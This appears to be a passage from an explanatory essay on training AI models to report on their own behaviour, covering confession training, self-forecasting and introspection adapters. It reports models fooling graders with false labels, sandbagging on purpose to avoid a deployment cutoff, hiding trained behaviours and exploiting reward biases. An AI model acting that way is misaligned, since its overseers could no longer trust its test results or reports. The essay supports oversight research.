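| | Confessed | Did not confess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved | 126 | 44 | 170 |
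| Behaved well | 0 | 830 | 830 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 170 contained misbehaviour. The model confessed in 126 of those, or 74 per cent, and didn't confess in the other 44. OpenAI averaged its results across several tests, so the real share of runs with misbehaviour may not be 17 per cent.

The confession rate is a better measure of honesty than the false-negative rate. A model that misbehaved in only 4 per cent of runs and denied it every time would have a false-negative rate of 4 per cent, slightly lower than OpenAI's.

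A clerk instead wants to know how likely it is that something went wrong when the agent confesses to nothing. In the invented runs, the probability is 44 out of 874, or 5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent before anyone asked for a confession. That would help the clerk decide what to read first, but it is still well above the 1.9 per cent review threshold, so the marketplace couldn't skip review just because the agent confessed to nothing.

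### Is the truth the easiest answer to reward?

A model that can learn to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the confession grader can be fooled, but argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn that grader's reward.

Their argument can be written as an inequality. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission, b the chance that it accepts a false denial, r the reward for an accepted confession, and f the reward that an admission costs the model elsewhere. Admitting the fault earns more on average when

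a × r − f > b × r.

In confession training f is zero, so honesty earns more whenever a is greater than b. For example, if false denials fool the grader half the time, honesty still earns more as long as the grader accepts more than half of the true admissions. In Google's run, an admission earned nothing and could only lose the model points (r was zero and f was positive), so silence always earned more.

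Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect *a* to be high. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, such as the line of code that prints the expected answers. A grader can also check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones.

OpenAI tested the argument by having a weak grader model score both the answers and the confessions in the word-count task. As training went on, the model learned to fool this grader with false labels like "(12)", and the grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The confessions still improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

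This is the best evidence for confessions, but a wrong word count is unusually easy to state and check. The refund agent's claim that it "compared invoice numbers before amounts" is much harder to check. In confession training, the grader doesn't have the true answer and rewards an account that the evidence seems to support. A true and a false account of the agent's internal process could both fit the visible evidence. In that case, a and b would be about equal, and the training would do little to favour the true account.

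The vendor could also accidentally reintroduce a penalty for admitting a fault. If it used confessions to find bad answers and lowered the reward for them, f would no longer be zero. The marketplace can safely use a confession to correct a payment, but the vendor should be careful about using confessions in training.

### Did the training make the model more honest?

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model already tended to report this correctly. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction and less likely to write that it was unsure.

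Results got worse on one test in which the model was told that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. The model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to stay below the limit. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted the wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason. Barak and colleagues consider these borderline cases, but the reason matters to an overseer. An agent that fails to match Polish invoices may just need help with Polish, but if it is failing on purpose, none of its test results can be trusted.

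The improvement elsewhere probably did not come from greater honesty. OpenAI's researchers examined failed confessions from before and after training and found no deliberate omissions. The failures came from confusion or ambiguous instructions. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough, which is useful but doesn't show what it would do if it had a reason to lie.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied that harder case in 2025, partly with models that researchers had trained to lie. Ordinary honesty training on other subjects raised the average share of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent across five unfamiliar tests. The team then tried to create a special section of the output where the model would only tell the truth. They trained the model to use a distinctive style there. They also trained it to lie in its normal answer and tell the truth in the special section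 when given the same questions. None of this worked better than training the normal answers to be honest and asking for the special section afterwards. On the tests, the special section contained the same lies as the normal answers.

The two sets of results are compatible, because OpenAI's tests gave the model chances to misbehave but little obvious pressure to lie about it afterwards. In another team's experiment, training a model to report honestly had almost no effect on other tests if the model was already honest in the training situations. Confession training could have the same weakness. Barak and colleagues hope that training at a larger scale will help. Their grader doesn't need correct answers, so OpenAI could add confessions to all of its ordinary training tasks, including those where models take shortcuts.

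They also compared confessions with written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. Many of the tests were about whether something like a hint had influenced an answer. On those, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession follows a fixed form, so it can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its main advantage is that it also works for models that write no reasoning.

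### Training forecasts on real outcomes

For some reports, the true answer becomes known later. If the refund agent states a 90 per cent chance that a match is correct, a clerk can check the match, and the vendor can score the estimate and use the score in training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies this kind of training to a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in text-based games about household tasks.

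After each action, the agent states the probability c that it will complete the task. Once the attempt is over, every estimate made during it earns

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best strategy under this formula is to state the true probability. If the agent succeeds in 20 per cent of such cases, an estimate of 20 per cent earns 0.84 on average, and an estimate of 90 per cent earns 0.35. The agent also earns a reward for completing the task, so it has no reason to fail just to prove a pessimistic forecast right.

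The study tried four versions of the reward:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% to 20% |

Calibration improved most, largely because the agent learned that it usually fails. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. An operator could have achieved much of this improvement without training, by correcting the estimates afterwards.

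The better ranking is more interesting because such a correction can't produce it. The trained agents recognised hard tasks sooner. At the first step, the untrained agent's estimates were little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70, but the untrained agent caught up within a few steps. If an operator had used the early estimates to pick the more promising half of the tasks, about 36 per cent of those tasks would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35 to 36 per cent with the trained ones. The gain could therefore be small for the marketplace, which has to choose among claims.

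Comparing the estimates with real outcomes helped, but the exact formula for scoring them seems to matter little. In a separate experiment with recorded attempts at online shopping, six ways of scoring the estimates gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Without any score for the estimates, the AUROC was 0.56.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can't check a model's report about its internal states against a later event, so to train such reports they have to create the states themselves. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to identify which one. The researchers knew the right answer because they had chosen the sentence.

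| Model | Correct sentence before training | Correct sentence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. These figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths, and the two larger models could already find the sentence every time under the best settings.

Hahami and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task that the training had not covered. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. One trained version of the 1B model improved from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent on average, which brought it only to about the level of guessing. They present this as evidence that the skill generalises. Some of what it learned did carry over, since accuracy under the best settings rose from 49.9 to 100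 per cent.

Variety in the training examples made a large difference. The 1B model reached only 28.2 per cent on the original task when the researchers always injected at the same layer, and 14.9 per cent when they injected random noise instead of concepts.

### Introspection adapters

An overseer would usually rather know about a model's bad habits than about an injected word. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted habits in copies of a model and trained the copies to report them. Their method has four steps:

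1. Make many copies of one model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B, and train a known behaviour into each. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another downplays fire risks. The researchers built 682 copies in eight categories, and their main adapter used six of these categories.
2. Write a correct description of each behaviour in the first person.
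3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked a general question about its peculiarities. In a further round of training, favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new model made from the same original, and ask it the same kind of question.

An auditor can remove the adapter afterwards, so the model that does the work stays unchanged. This avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar found, where training a model to describe its behaviour changed that behaviour.

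Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on models that other researchers had built in quite different ways:

| Models tested | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models with a hidden behaviour, trained not to admit it | An AI auditor identified the behaviour 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool, 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals |
| Nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code | One of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time | None reported |
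| One model with 52 behaviours that serve a hidden goal | Reported 16 of the behaviours | Two without the adapter |
| Two models that underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claimed deliberate underperformance | 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours |

The first result is the most impressive, because these models had been trained not to disclose what the auditor was looking for. But the auditor could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one match to succeed. The adapter also beat the next-best tool by only six percentage points, so auditors have good reason to use it alongside other tools.

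The adapter was better at finding behaviours than their causes. The model with 52 behaviours had learned to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. It reported many of the resulting habits but never the goal behind them. The models that answered coded requests reported complying with harmful requests but didn't mention the code.

Even very small adapters worked fairly well. In tests on Qwen3-14B, an adapter that changed a single layer in the simplest possible way achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already contained the information and that the adapter mainly brought it out. They don't claim this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires privileged access.

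### How many of the reports are false?

Adapters also produce many false reports. A model that has none of the behaviours used in training still tends to report one of them, and the problem is especially bad when the adapter is attached to the original model.

The two models that underperform on purpose show how much this weakens a report. Suppose an auditor takes one answer from each of 1,000 of a vendor's models, 100 of which underperform on purpose. At the measured rates, 33 of those 100 would say they do, but so would 142 of the other 900. Only 19 per cent of the models that say they underperform on purpose would actually do so. That is nearly double the original 10 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look at a model but not to reject it.

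The real figure could be better or worse than 15.8 per cent, which comes from models with other bad behaviours because the researchers had no harmless models of the right kind to compare. They also warn that the adapter may have picked up on some unrelated similarity between the two underperforming models and its training examples. The reports usually got the details wrong too. They tended to repeat details from the training examples, for instance that the model answers certain questions incorrectly unless the user supplies a password.

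Making the adapter more cautious can reduce false reports, but it can also hide real problems. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless behaviours to the training, reports of certain harmful behaviours in new models fell from an average of 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect the adapter had learned to expect good behaviour.

### How well do the gains transfer?

A vendor can only train on the problems it has thought of, so the value of a trained report depends on whether it also covers others. In a series of tests with Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories used in training from one to seven. For new behaviours of a familiar kind, the share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. For the 56 models with hidden behaviours, it rose from 1.9 to only 10.0 per cent with five categories and then stopped improving. (These are shares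 of single answers from a smaller model, which is why they are so much lower than the auditor's 59 per cent.)

Larger models may report more accurately. With an adapter, accuracy on new behaviours of a familiar kind rose from 37.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. All the models stayed below 10 per cent without an adapter, so size alone did not produce better reports.

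Transfer is also weaker when the original model already had the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. Adapters reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when the behaviours were added later, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when they were present throughout the adapter's training. Without an adapter, the figure was zero. So if the refund agent's vendor bought a model that already gave in to threats, an adapter trained on copies of that model would probably fail to report this most of the time.

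The vendor can therefore expect the most from training the agent to forecast its own success, because clerks' checks supply the true answers and future claims will resemble past ones. It could also train the agent to report habits that the vendor can plant in copies of the agent, such as paying when a supplier makes a threat. Reports about internal process are the hardest to train, because somebody first has to establish what the process was. Plunkett and colleagues did this for decision weights by estimating them from the model's choices.

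For the refund agent, the vendor could train some copies to prioritize invoice numbers and others to prioritize amounts, and confirm the difference using invoices where the two conflict. It could then train the copies to report which they use. It would still need to test copies left out of this training, including some that rely on something else, such as the date. If the copies that rely on the date also report using invoice numbers, the agent has only learned to give the answers its trainers expected.
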